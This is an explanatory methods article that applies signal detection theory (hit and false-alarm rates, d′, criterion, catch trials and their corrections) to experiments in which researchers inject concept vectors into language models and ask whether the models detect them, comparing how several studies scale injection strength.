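# Measuring whether language models detect injected concepts with the methods of psychophysics

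## Concept injection as a detection experiment

In a concept injection experiment, a researcher chooses a concept such as "bread", finds a pattern of numbers inside a language model that represents it, adds the pattern to the model's calculations while the model reads a question, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. On other trials, the researcher asks the same question and adds nothing. This closely resembles a detection task in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how a person's reports about a stimulus depend on the stimulus. In one such task, a listener reports whether there was a tone. Psychophysicists have long-established methods for scoring the listener's reports, and these are easy to apply to a model's answers, but it is much less obvious that the resulting scores mean the same thing for a model as for a listener.

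Researchers inject concepts because they cannot tell from conversation alone whether a model's statements about itself are true. Models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, so a fluent self-description may imitate that text without reflecting the model's internal state. Injecting a concept lets researchers control one fact about that state and compare it with the model's report.

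### Adding a concept to the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

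Since the layers themselves work by addition, an experimenter can add something too. Write h for the residual stream at one position and one layer, v for the concept vector, and α (alpha) for the injection strength. The injection replaces h with

h′ = h + α·v

and all later layers compute with h′. If h were the two numbers (3, 1), v were (0.5, −1) and α were 2, then h′ would be (4, −1); real residual streams have thousands of entries. The text in front of the model stays exactly as it was.

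The concept vector comes from the model's own activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Most later work follows the method that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the same recording over 100 baseline words. The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common, such as the fact that an answer is due, and leaves what is particular to the word, though Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one.

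### Lindsey's protocol

In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that he is an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its mind, that he will do so on 50% of trials, and that the rest are controls. The model's first turn is a scripted "Ok." The experimenter then begins a line with "Trial 1" and asks "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins at the blank line just before "Trial 1" and continues until the end of the model's answer, so the model reads the instructions before the vector is added.

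This procedure differs from a typical experiment with human observers in two ways. A listener normally completes hundreds of trials and learns what a faint tone sounds like, whereas the model gets one trial per conversation, without practice, feedback or memory of earlier trials. The tone has also usually ended by the time the listener answers, but the vector continues to affect every word of the model's reply.

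Lindsey tested nine publicly released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 target words such as dust, trumpets, secrecy and milk. He injected concepts at layers spaced evenly through each model and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each combination of model, layer and strength, he ran 50 trials, drawing the concept at random and sampling the model's answer at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

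Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. For a success, Lindsey required four things at once:

- The model answers yes.
- It names the right concept, or a closely related one.
- It claims the detection before it writes the concept word.
- The reply is coherent, without garbled text or invented scenery.

The third condition is needed because the vector keeps influencing the model while it writes its reply. In one trial with "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection, then wrote that its state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its verdict. By that point the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, as could a reader with no access to its internals.

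Opus 4.1 met all four conditions on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength. That strength was 2, though 4 worked about as well. Claude Opus 4 performed about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other models did worse. On 100 catch trials, which had no injection, no production model claimed to detect anything, but some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, often did.

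The 20% rate represents about ten successes in 50 trials, with a standard error near six percentage points. It is also the highest rate in the grid of settings Lindsey searched, so a new run at the same setting would probably score a little lower. Lindsey worried that a model injected with the concept of bread might claim a detection only because the prompt gave it no other way to mention bread. In a second run, he added a line inviting the model to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still scored 18% on 50 trials, which offers some reassurance.

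The model failed in several ways. At low strengths, it usually just denied an injection. At high strengths, the concept took over the answer. When "vegetables" was injected, for example, the model said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Some replies fell between these extremes. When "ocean" was injected, the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

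### Why 20% is not a hit rate

In a detection task, the hit rate is the share of stimulus trials on which the observer reports a stimulus. Lindsey's 20% is the share of injection trials on which the model both reports an injection and names the concept. A listener who says "yes, a tone" but gets the pitch wrong has still detected the tone. By the same reasoning, a model that answers "yes, something about water" to an injection of "bread" has scored a hit, but Lindsey's judge counts it as a failure. On catch trials, any claim of an injection counts as a false alarm, whatever the concept. Because the two rates use different criteria, the difference between them, which Lindsey uses to rank the models, understates detection wherever a model detects injections it cannot name.

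*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, MIT and elsewhere using openly available models, shows how large the gap can be. It reports three rates separately: detection given an injection, detection given none, and detection together with correct naming given an injection. For Google's Gemma3-27B at strength 2, the detection rate was 10.8% and the rate of detection with correct naming was 4.6%, so Lindsey's rule would have excluded more than half of the hits.

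Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, without explaining the experiment, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The model said yes 20% of the time without an injection. With an injection at the same layer and strength as before, it said yes 42% of the time, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. The detection rate is therefore 42% if every yes counts, and 4% if only replies that suggest awareness of the concept count.

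A "detection rate" in this literature may include naming the injected concept, so its definition is worth checking first. Naming the concept is best called "identification" and kept separate from detection.

### A faint tone in noise

Even a pure hit rate has a defect, which signal detection theory is designed to correct. Suppose a listener hears a steady hiss through headphones. On half the trials a faint tone is mixed into the hiss, and after each trial the listener says yes or no to whether there was a tone. On a tone trial, yes is a hit and no is a miss. On a trial with hiss alone, yes is a false alarm and no is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the fraction of tone trials answered yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the fraction of hiss-only trials answered yes. These two numbers summarize the listener's performance, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is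 1 − F.

A listener who says yes on 84% of tone trials may have excellent hearing, or she may have mediocre hearing and a low bar for saying yes. We can't tell which from her hit rate alone, because good hearing and willingness to say yes both raise it. We also need her answers on trials with only hiss. If she says yes on 16% of those, she was hearing something of the tone, but if she says yes on 84% of them, her answers didn't depend on whether the tone was there.

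The same problem arises in injection experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested the base version of Gemma3-27B, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant. The base model reported an injection on about 40% of injection trials, nearly four times the chat assistant's rate at strength 2. But it also reported one on 42.3% of catch trials, so its reports did not help distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

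The theory assumes that each trial produces a value in the listener's head, the amount of evidence for a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes this value as the apparent loudness of the trial. It varies because the hiss, the activity of her nerves and her attention all fluctuate. Over many hiss trials the values form a bell-shaped distribution, and over many tone trials they form another, shifted towards higher values. When the tone is faint the two distributions overlap, so some stretches of plain hiss sound more like a tone than some of the tones do. The listener chooses a criterion and says yes when the value is above it. H is the proportion of the tone distribution above the criterion, and F is the proportion of the hiss distribution above it.

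Two quantities describe the listener's performance. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. Better hearing increases d′. Telling her that false alarms will cost her money increases c without changing d′.

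### Computing d′ and c

We can compute these two hidden quantities from the two observed rates using z, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a given proportion, z gives the point below which that proportion of a bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

Put the centre of the hiss distribution at 0 and that of the tone distribution at d′, give both a spread of 1, and call the listener's cut-off k. The share of hiss trials above k is F, which makes z(F) equal to −k. The share of tone trials above k is H, which makes z(H) equal to d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k:

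d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint between the two distributions lies at d′/2, and the distance of the cut-off from it is k − d′/2. In terms of the rates this is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means reluctance to say yes, a negative c readiness. Stanislaw and Todorov work through a listener with H = 0.9332 and F = 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5. She hears well and says yes rather freely. (Some authors drop the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so it pays to check.)

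Comparing three invented listeners shows why the formulas are useful. Listeners A and C have the same rates as two people in a face-recognition test that *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses as an example.

| Listener | H | F | H − F | d′ (rounded) | c (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 2 | −1 |

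A is twice as sensitive as B, although their hit rates are the same. The difference H − F scores C well below A even though the two are equally sensitive, because C says yes more often. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore list it among the measures that confuse sensitivity with bias. Lindsey ranks models by a difference of this kind, which distorts the ranking little while false alarms stay at zero, but more when some of the models produce many.

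Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) can be calculated for Lindsey's unannounced question because its scoring did not depend on naming the concept. With H = 0.42 and F = 0.20, d′ is 0.64 and c is 0.52, which indicate weak sensitivity and a moderate bias against reporting a detection, though the margin of error is wide at this number of trials. His main result is harder to use because its false-alarm rate is exactly zero, which makes z(F) minus infinity. Even with a corrected F, the calculation would need a true hit rate instead of the 20%, which did depend on naming.

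The d′ formula also measures sensitivity free of bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers cannot test either assumption, and that the assumption of equal standard deviations is often doubtful. Testing it requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings.

### Thresholds, curves and forced choice

The experimenter can also vary the tone's loudness and plot the rate of yes answers at each level. The resulting curve, called a psychometric function, typically rises from near the false-alarm rate towards 1. The threshold is the loudness at which the curve reaches a chosen rate, often one half.

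A threshold measured from yes-or-no answers, like the hit rate, depends on how willing the listener is to say yes, because a reluctant listener needs a louder tone before she does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a different decision by language models, whether a situation calls for using a tool. They scored each question by how much the tool would help and fitted a logistic curve to the rate of yes answers, with a slope a and a crossing point τ where the curve passes one half. They interpreted the slope as sensitivity. The crossing point, which a psychophysicist might report as a threshold, had a correlation of 0.999 with the ratio c/d′ across 21 models. It shifts when a model becomes either more reluctant to say yes or less sensitive.

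Forced choice removes the need for a cut-off. Each trial contains one tone and one or more stretches of plain hiss, and the listener must say which was the tone. She picks the alternative with the most evidence of a tone. As long as she has no prior preference for one of the alternatives, the share of correct answers measures her sensitivity directly. With two alternatives, guessing gives 50% correct.

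Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a true value plus random error, so a person comparing 20 grams with 18 will sometimes feel the lighter weight as heavier, and the frequency of such mistakes measures how far apart the two sensations are. Link argued in *Rediscovering the Past* (1994) that this was the first theory to apply Gaussian error to human discrimination, and that response bias was a later addition. Psychologists added it in the 1950s, and the 1966 book by David Green and John Swets, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard statement of the combined theory.

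### What the tone experiment takes for granted

The formulas give a number for almost any pair of rates. Whether that number can be called a sensitivity depends on how closely the observer's situation resembles the listener's, and with an injection there are reasons to doubt the resemblance at nearly every point.

Experimenters can measure a tone's magnitude without asking the listener, in decibels that are the same in every laboratory, but the strength of an injection is given by α, which multiplies a vector whose length can depend on the concept, the layer and the model. Lindsey had his best results with Opus 4.1 at strengths 2 and 4. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the best setting for Gemma3-27B was also strength 4, at layer 37 of 62, but the two values may not be comparable.

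The listener's overlapping distributions come from randomness in the hiss, the ear and the brain, but a transformer that reads the same prompt twice computes the same residual stream, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Lindsey's catch trials all use the same words, so the model has the same internal evidence each time, and its replies vary only because it samples tokens at random. Its internal state does vary across injection trials, but chiefly because the injected concept changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* sorted 500 concepts by how often Gemma3-27B detected them, and the model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. A hit rate pooled over such a set averages easy stimuli with hard ones, as if some of the tones in the booth had been much louder than others.

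The listener may set her criterion anywhere, provided the tone itself does not shift it. A tone has no obvious way of making her readier to say yes except by being heard. The injected vector, however, enters the stream from which the model computes its answer, and might raise the probability of "yes" directly. H would then rise while F stayed the same, and d′ would be positive even if the model had detected nothing. Catch trials cannot reveal this because they contain no vector. Lindsey tested for this effect by asking unrelated yes-or-no questions under injection, and found none.

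The theory also assumes that the response depends on a single quantity, the evidence. The reply about the calm ocean fits this assumption poorly, because it counts as a miss even though its wording shows that the concept influenced it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection and naming to largely distinct mechanisms in different layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by another group, reports that priming, meaning earlier exposure that makes some answers more available, improved correct naming more than it improved detection in both models tested. If a model holds several signals of this sort, a d′ calculated from its yes-or-no answers measures only the signal that determines those answers, which may not be the most sensitive one.

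## Choosing a scale for the strength of the injection

Injection strength has no unit like the decibel, so researchers must choose a scale before they can compare injections. They have used or proposed four: the raw multiplier, the vector's length relative to the activations around it, how easily an ideal detector could pick it up, and how much it changes the model's output.

### The raw multiplier

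The simplest scale is α itself. Following Lindsey, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald used it in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, multiplying the concept vector by α without first normalizing the vector's length.

The vector v is the concept's recording minus the average recording for the baseline words, so adding v to that average gives back the concept's recording. At α = 1, the injection therefore shifts the activation about as far as naming the word in the prompt would, and at α = 4, four times as far. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to detect injections and also left their vectors unnormalised, so that the data, rather than a convention, would set the length.

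The drawback is that the length of the raw vector varies a great deal. According to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), an injection study of models that read images as well as text, raw concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B become about twenty times longer between layers 21 and 41. An experimenter who uses α = 2 at both layers therefore adds a far longer vector at layer 41 than at layer 21. The residual stream may have grown too, which would cancel part of the difference, but the reader can't work out how much from α alone. Lengths can also differ between concepts, so a model that detects "bread" more often than "secrecy" may do so only because the "bread" vector was longer.

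α also does not carry over from one model to another. Lederman and Mahowald tested strengths from 3.5 to 6 on Qwen3-235B and from 3 to 11 on Llama 3.1 405B. They kept only strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and the peak detection rate was at least 25%. For Llama, this left strengths from 7 to 10. The ranges they kept for the two models do not overlap, although they made the vectors in the same way.

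### Length relative to the residual stream

The second scale first shrinks or stretches the concept vector to length 1, written v̂, and then multiplies it by a reference length r taken from the model's own activations:

h′ = h + α·r·v̂

Now α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation, and α = 0.2 adds one a fifth as long.

Two recent studies use this scale for localization, in which the model must say where in the text the injection took place. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injects into one of ten candidate tokens and sets r to the length of that token's own activation. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) injects into one of nine sentences and sets r to the median activation length over the tokens of nine sample sentences at the same layer. A token with an unusually long activation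 therefore gets an unusually long injection under the first rule, but one of the same length as its neighbours' under the second.

Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a layer responds mainly to the stream's direction. An injection's relative length is therefore a good measure of its strength, because it affects how far the injection turns the stream. If v̂ is perpendicular to h, an injection at α = 0.2 turns the stream by 11 degrees, at α = 1 by 45 degrees, and at α = 4 by 76 degrees, which leaves little of the token's original direction.

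Some absolute strengths can also be converted to the relative scale. Hahami and colleagues (2025) reported a localization result with a coefficient of 5 on a vector of length 1, at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rubin and colleagues measured the median activation there as 2.464, so the relative strength was 5/2.464, or about 2.03.

However, as Rubin and colleagues state, equal relative length does not mean equal effect. At α = 4, their largest model, OLMo 3 32B, picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0 but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6, where guessing would give 11%. Zou and colleagues calibrated the strength for best accuracy, which gave 3, 6 and 5 for their Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Those vectors are several times longer than the activations they are added to, yet the task was only moderately easy, with the models finding the right token on 44%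 to 66% of trials, averaged over several ways of labelling the candidates.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

A tone of fixed intensity is easier to hear at pitches where the background noise is quieter. Variation in a model's activations is like this noise in that it is greater in some directions than in others. Rivera and Africa derived a measure of injection strength that takes this into account.

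Rivera and Africa describe the natural variation with a covariance matrix, Σ. To estimate it, one would record the residual stream at the chosen layer and position over many prompts. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry of the activation vector, and the rest of the matrix holds how much each pair of entries varies together. They assume that the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that an injection moves the mean by αv without changing the spread. This is the equal-spread assumption behind d′, extended from one dimension to thousands.

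A detector has to reduce the whole vector to one number that it can compare with a criterion. Let it subtract the mean and take a weighted sum of the entries, with weights w:

s = wᵀ(h′ − μ)

Without an injection, s is zero on average and its variance is wᵀΣw. With an injection, its average is α·wᵀv and its variance is unchanged. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is therefore

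α·wᵀv / √(wᵀΣw)

It remains to choose the weights. A good detector should attend to entries that the injection changes a lot and discount those that vary a lot anyway, and w = Σ⁻¹v does both. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a standard result of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, guarantees that no other detector achieves a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate. With these weights, both wᵀv and wᵀΣw equal vᵀΣ⁻¹v, and the distance becomes

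signal-to-noise ratio = α·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In a stream with only two directions, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 100, an injection at α = 2 can add a vector v of length 1 along either direction, scaled by α. Along the low-variance direction, vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 1, so the ratio α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is 2. Along the high-variance direction, vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 1/100, so the ratio is 0.2. Both injections add a vector of length 2, but an ideal detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% would detect the first 64% of the time and the second 7% of the time. The second would need α = 20 to be detected as often as the first.

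This is the most attractive of the four scales for a psychophysicist, because the ratio equals the d′ of an ideal observer who knows the vector, its strength and the natural variation. An experimenter could compare the model's measured d′ with this value, as psychophysicists compare human listeners with ideal ones.

In practice, Σ is hard to estimate. The residual stream of OLMo 3 32B has 5,120 entries, so Σ contains about 13 million distinct numbers. An estimate from fewer than 5,120 recordings has no inverse unless the experimenter adds further assumptions. The result also depends on which prompts the experimenter uses for the estimate.

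A more basic difficulty is that many of the experiments lack the noise that the formula assumes. Σ stands for variation across similar prompts. Rivera and Africa acknowledge that there is no such variation when the prompt stays the same, as it does on Lindsey's catch trials. An observer who knew the exact activation for that prompt could therefore detect any injection, however small.

The ratio also measures what an ideal detector could extract, which may not be what the model uses. Concept vectors come from differences between natural recordings, so they probably lie in directions where activations vary widely, while a random vector lies mostly in directions where they vary little. At equal length, the random vector would then have the higher ratio, although Zou and colleagues found that models could hardly localize random vectors.

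### The effect on the model's output

The fourth scale measures how much the vector changes the model's predictions, rather than the vector itself. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) developed it for a testing framework of the same name (OWMI), which mostly zeroes, scales or replaces activations and does not inject concepts. The method is easy to apply to concept vectors.

The model reads a fixed text twice, once with the intervention and once without. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives two distributions, p and q. Ferrara compares them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With m as the average of p and q,

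JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p·ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q·ln(q/m)

where Σ now means a sum over tokens. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the intervention, and 0.5 each with it, the divergence is about 0.10. Ferrara averages this value over positions.

In impact matching, the experimenter adjusts the length of one vector until it disturbs the predictions as much as another does, as measured by this average. Ferrara argues that a random vector usually disturbs the predictions less than a meaningful one of the same length, so a comparison at equal length makes the meaningful vector look more distinctive than it is.

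The matching doesn't always succeed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Ferrara's random direction produced a divergence of 0.231 against a target of 0.234. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, it produced 0.080 against a target of 0.057, about 40% too much. For the other six models, Ferrara used random vectors of length 1 and did no matching. Researchers who say they matched two injections by impact should publish the divergences they achieved.

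Using divergence as the scale can also make the experiment circular. If the text ends with the question about an injected thought, a shift from "no" to "yes" is part of the measured divergence, so the injections that the model reports will count as strong because it reports them. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring divergence on unrelated text before the detection trials begin. Sorting trials by divergence afterwards is also risky, because the divergence is a consequence of the injection. Ferrara therefore proposes a dose-response model based on the strength the experimenter set, but reports no estimates from it. A small divergence also doesn't prove that the injection had little effect inside the model, since later layers can compensate for a disturbance.

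For most experiments, it seems best to set the strength by relative length and also report the divergence. Relative length takes little compute, and the experimenter can control it. The signal-to-noise ratio is worth the extra work when the aim is to compare a model with an ideal detector.

### Layer, tokens and duration

The visibility of a light depends on its intensity, its duration and where it falls on the retina. An injection likewise has a duration and a location, both in the model's layers and in the text.

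The layer can matter more than the strength. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at layer 30 and 3.6% at layer 80, averaged over strengths. The best layer also depends on the task. Zou and colleagues got their best localization by injecting at layers 0 to 3, whereas Lindsey got his best results about two thirds of the way through the model. Rivera and Africa trained and tested versions of Gemma 2 9B with injections at several depths. The versions with injections halfway through the model or later detected at least 95% of them, but the version trained on injections a quarter of the way through reported an injection on every trial that had none.

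The token span determines how many copies of the vector the model receives. Zou and colleagues add one copy, while Rubin and colleagues add one to every token of the words in a sentence, so "The dog barks loudly" receives at least four. There is no reason to assume that an injection at half the strength on twice as many tokens is equally detectable, although a very brief flash of light at half the intensity and twice the duration is about equally visible. Position within the prompt may matter less, since Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned Gemma detected between 84% and 93% of injections at the first, middle or last token.

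The experimenter must also choose when the injection stops. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald ended it at the last token of the user's turn instead of continuing through the answer. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but with injections at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the concept much less often. Duration therefore affects identification more than detection, at least in this model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) confined the injection to an earlier part of the context and still found signs of detection in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. This is possible because attention lets later tokens use what the model computed at earlier ones. One reason to stop early, which Ferrara gives, is that an injection still active while the model reads the question may change how the model understands it.

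### What "strength 4" means in four studies

| Study | Length of the vector added at α = 4 | Layer | Tokens that receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | 4 × the raw concept vector | 20 to 90 | From just before "Trial 1", usually to the end of the answer |
| Rivera and Africa | 4 × the raw concept vector | About two thirds of the way up | Last token of the prompt |
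| Zou and colleagues | 4 × that token's own activation | 0 or 3 at the chosen settings | One of ten candidates |
| Rubin and colleagues | 4 × the median activation | 0 in the main comparison | All words of one sentence |

Even within one model and layer, the numbers differ. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strength 4 on Hahami and colleagues' scale is a vector of length 4. On Rubin and colleagues' scale it is 4 × 2.464, or about 9.9. A raw multiplier could come out above or below either, depending on the length of the concept vector. Writing ‖v‖ for that length, the conversion is

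relative strength = α·‖v‖ / r

and a reader can carry it out only if the report gives ‖v‖ and r. Conversion equates lengths only. It does nothing about one study injecting into a single token and another into a whole answer.

### What a report must state

For another laboratory to reproduce an injection, the report has to give:

- The exact model and the injection layer, including whether the numbering starts at 0 and whether the vector goes in before or after that layer's computation.
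- The prompt, token and layer that supplied the concept vector, and the baseline words. Rubin and colleagues used 99 baseline words, Rivera and Africa 152, and Zou and colleagues the English words in each model's vocabulary.
- The formula for the added vector, with the value of r and the average and spread of ‖v‖ across concepts, at every layer tested.
- The first and last tokens that receive the vector, and whether the injection continues while the model answers.
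- For strengths set by signal-to-noise ratio, the prompts and the method behind the estimate of Σ; for strengths set by divergence, the text, the positions and the divergence achieved in each condition.

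## Running catch trials and computing sensitivity and bias

Once the injection is fixed, a detection experiment yields four counts: yes and no answers on injection trials, and yes and no answers on catch trials. Studies in this literature typically report a modest number of hits and no false alarms. This result is awkward to score, although it looks ideal. In an invented example, a model says yes on 20 of 100 injection trials and never on a catch trial. A yes counts whether or not the model names the concept.

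### What a clean set of catch trials proves

Papers usually report zero false alarms as a false-positive rate of 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If the model outputs "yes" with probability F on each catch trial, the chance of no false alarms in N independent trials is (1 − F)^N. The 95% upper bound on F is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small F, (1 − F)^N is close to e^(−NF), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/N.

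Lindsey ran 100 catch trials on each production model, which puts the upper bound on each model's false-alarm rate at about 3%. Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 catch trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, which puts the bounds at about 10% and 6%. They ran far more injection trials, 61,575 on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama.

A 10% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is well below Qwen's detection rate at layer 30, which was over 50%, but above its rate at layer 80, which was 3.6%. A model that said yes on 3.6% of all trials, injected or not, would have a one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms in 30 catch trials. Lederman and Mahowald report that detection was above zero at every layer, but 30 catch trials are too few to show that it was above the false-alarm rate at layer 80. The same doubt applies, somewhat less strongly, to Llama at layer 70, where the detection rate was 4.3%.

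To claim a false-alarm rate below 1%, an experimenter needs about 300 catch trials without a false alarm, and for 0.1% about 3,000. These trials add little compute because one set can be reused for every layer and strength tested with the same prompt. Pooling trials across models is a poor substitute for running enough on each model. Lindsey's nine models together give 900 trials without a false alarm, which puts a bound of 0.3% on their average rate, but one model's rate could be well above that. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data across observers only when their sensitivity and bias are comparable.

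### Why d′ becomes infinite, and the usual repair

The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) gives no usable value when the false-alarm rate F is 0. The noise distribution is a bell curve whose tail never reaches zero, so some of it lies above any finite criterion the listener sets. A false-alarm rate of exactly zero would require an infinitely high criterion, so z(0) is minus infinity and d′ is infinite.

Two repairs are common. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), and leaves all other rates alone. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, whether or not any of them is zero:

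H = (hits + 0.5) / (injection trials + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (catch trials + 1)

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules by simulating 10,000 yes-or-no experiments with a known d′ for each combination of settings. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true d′, and its average estimate was always too low, whereas the average from the 1/(2N) rule could be too low or too high. Both rules were less accurate with few trials and with criteria far from neutral. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56.

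In the worked example, the corrected hit rate is 20.5/101, or 0.203, with a z value of −0.83. With 100 catch trials, the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/101, or 0.005, with a z value of −2.58. So d′ is 1.75, and c is 1.71, which indicates a strong bias toward answering no. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger control group.

| Catch trials, all answered no | Corrected F | d′ | c | d′ with F at its 95% upper bound | d′ for a model that never says yes |
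|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1.91 | 0.71 |

The hit rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is zero in every row, but d′ nearly doubles from top to bottom. Part of the increase is legitimate, since a thousand clean catch trials are better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than thirty. But the corrected F comes from adding half a false alarm to a count of zero, so N alone determines it. Two laboratories could test the same model, obtain d′ values of 1.31 and 2.46, and wrongly conclude that one prompt works much better than the other. The 1/(2N) rule hardly helps, as it gives 1.29, 1.73 and 2.45.

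The fifth column keeps H at 20% and sets F to the highest rate consistent with the catch trials. This gives a lower limit, which is more honest to report for a control group with no false alarms. There is no matching upper limit, because the data are also consistent with an F arbitrarily close to zero.

The last column shows a side effect of unequal group sizes. A model that always answers no has no sensitivity, but with 100 injection trials and 1,000 catch trials, the log-linear rule gives it a d′ of 0.71. With equal numbers of trials, the two corrections cancel and d′ is 0.

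The log-linear value can overestimate d′ in a single experiment. Hautus's finding that it underestimates d′ concerns the average over many experiments, and his lowest true false-alarm rate was 5%. If our model's true hit and false-alarm rates are 20% and 1%, its true d′ is 1.48. It has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 catch trials, and when that happens the corrected estimate is 1.75.

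Some researchers avoid z by using A′, an index that Stanislaw and Todorov describe as popular but controversial. It runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. When F is zero, its formula reduces to 0.75 + H/4, which is 0.80 in the example for any number of catch trials. A model with a single hit in 100 trials would score 0.7525. So when F is zero, which is when researchers would want to use A′, it hardly distinguishes a good detector from a very poor one.

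### Hit rate minus false-alarm rate

Many injection papers report H − F instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for example, uses it to rank training methods. This difference needs no correction, and it is 20 percentage points in all three rows of the worked example.

However, the same difference between H and F can correspond to very different sensitivities. The difference is 20 points both for a model with H = 21% and F = 1% and for one with H = 60% and F = 40%, but d′ is 1.52 for the first and 0.51 for the second. On the signal detection account, the first model is three times as sensitive and strongly biased toward saying no (c = 1.57), while the second has no bias. The sensitivities differ because the z function stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where one percentage point spans a wider range of z values than it does near one half.

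Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64, on a benchmark of when to call a tool, but opposite biases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, so these figures correspond to H − F of 0.30 and 0.28. Neither measure shows that gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

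Within one model and prompt, d′ and H − F rank layers or strengths in the same order. All settings share the same catch trials, and so the same false-alarm rate F, which means both measures rank them by hit rate H. The choice of measure matters when researchers compare models, prompts or training stages, because F then changes too.

A drawback of d′ is that it assumes normal distributions, and yes-or-no answers can't test that assumption. The assumption matters most at very low false-alarm rates, because d′ then depends on the shape of the noise distribution two or three standard deviations from its centre. H − F doesn't assume normality. A report should therefore give both measures, along with the four counts needed to compute them.

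### How many of each, and what to match

If each conversation contains only one trial, the model can't learn from experience how often injections occur, unlike a listener who hears many trials in a tone-detection experiment. Only the proportion stated in the prompt can influence it, so the experimenter can choose the actual number of injection and catch trials on statistical grounds alone. One prompt variant in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* states that injections occur on 20% of trials, when the actual share is 50%.

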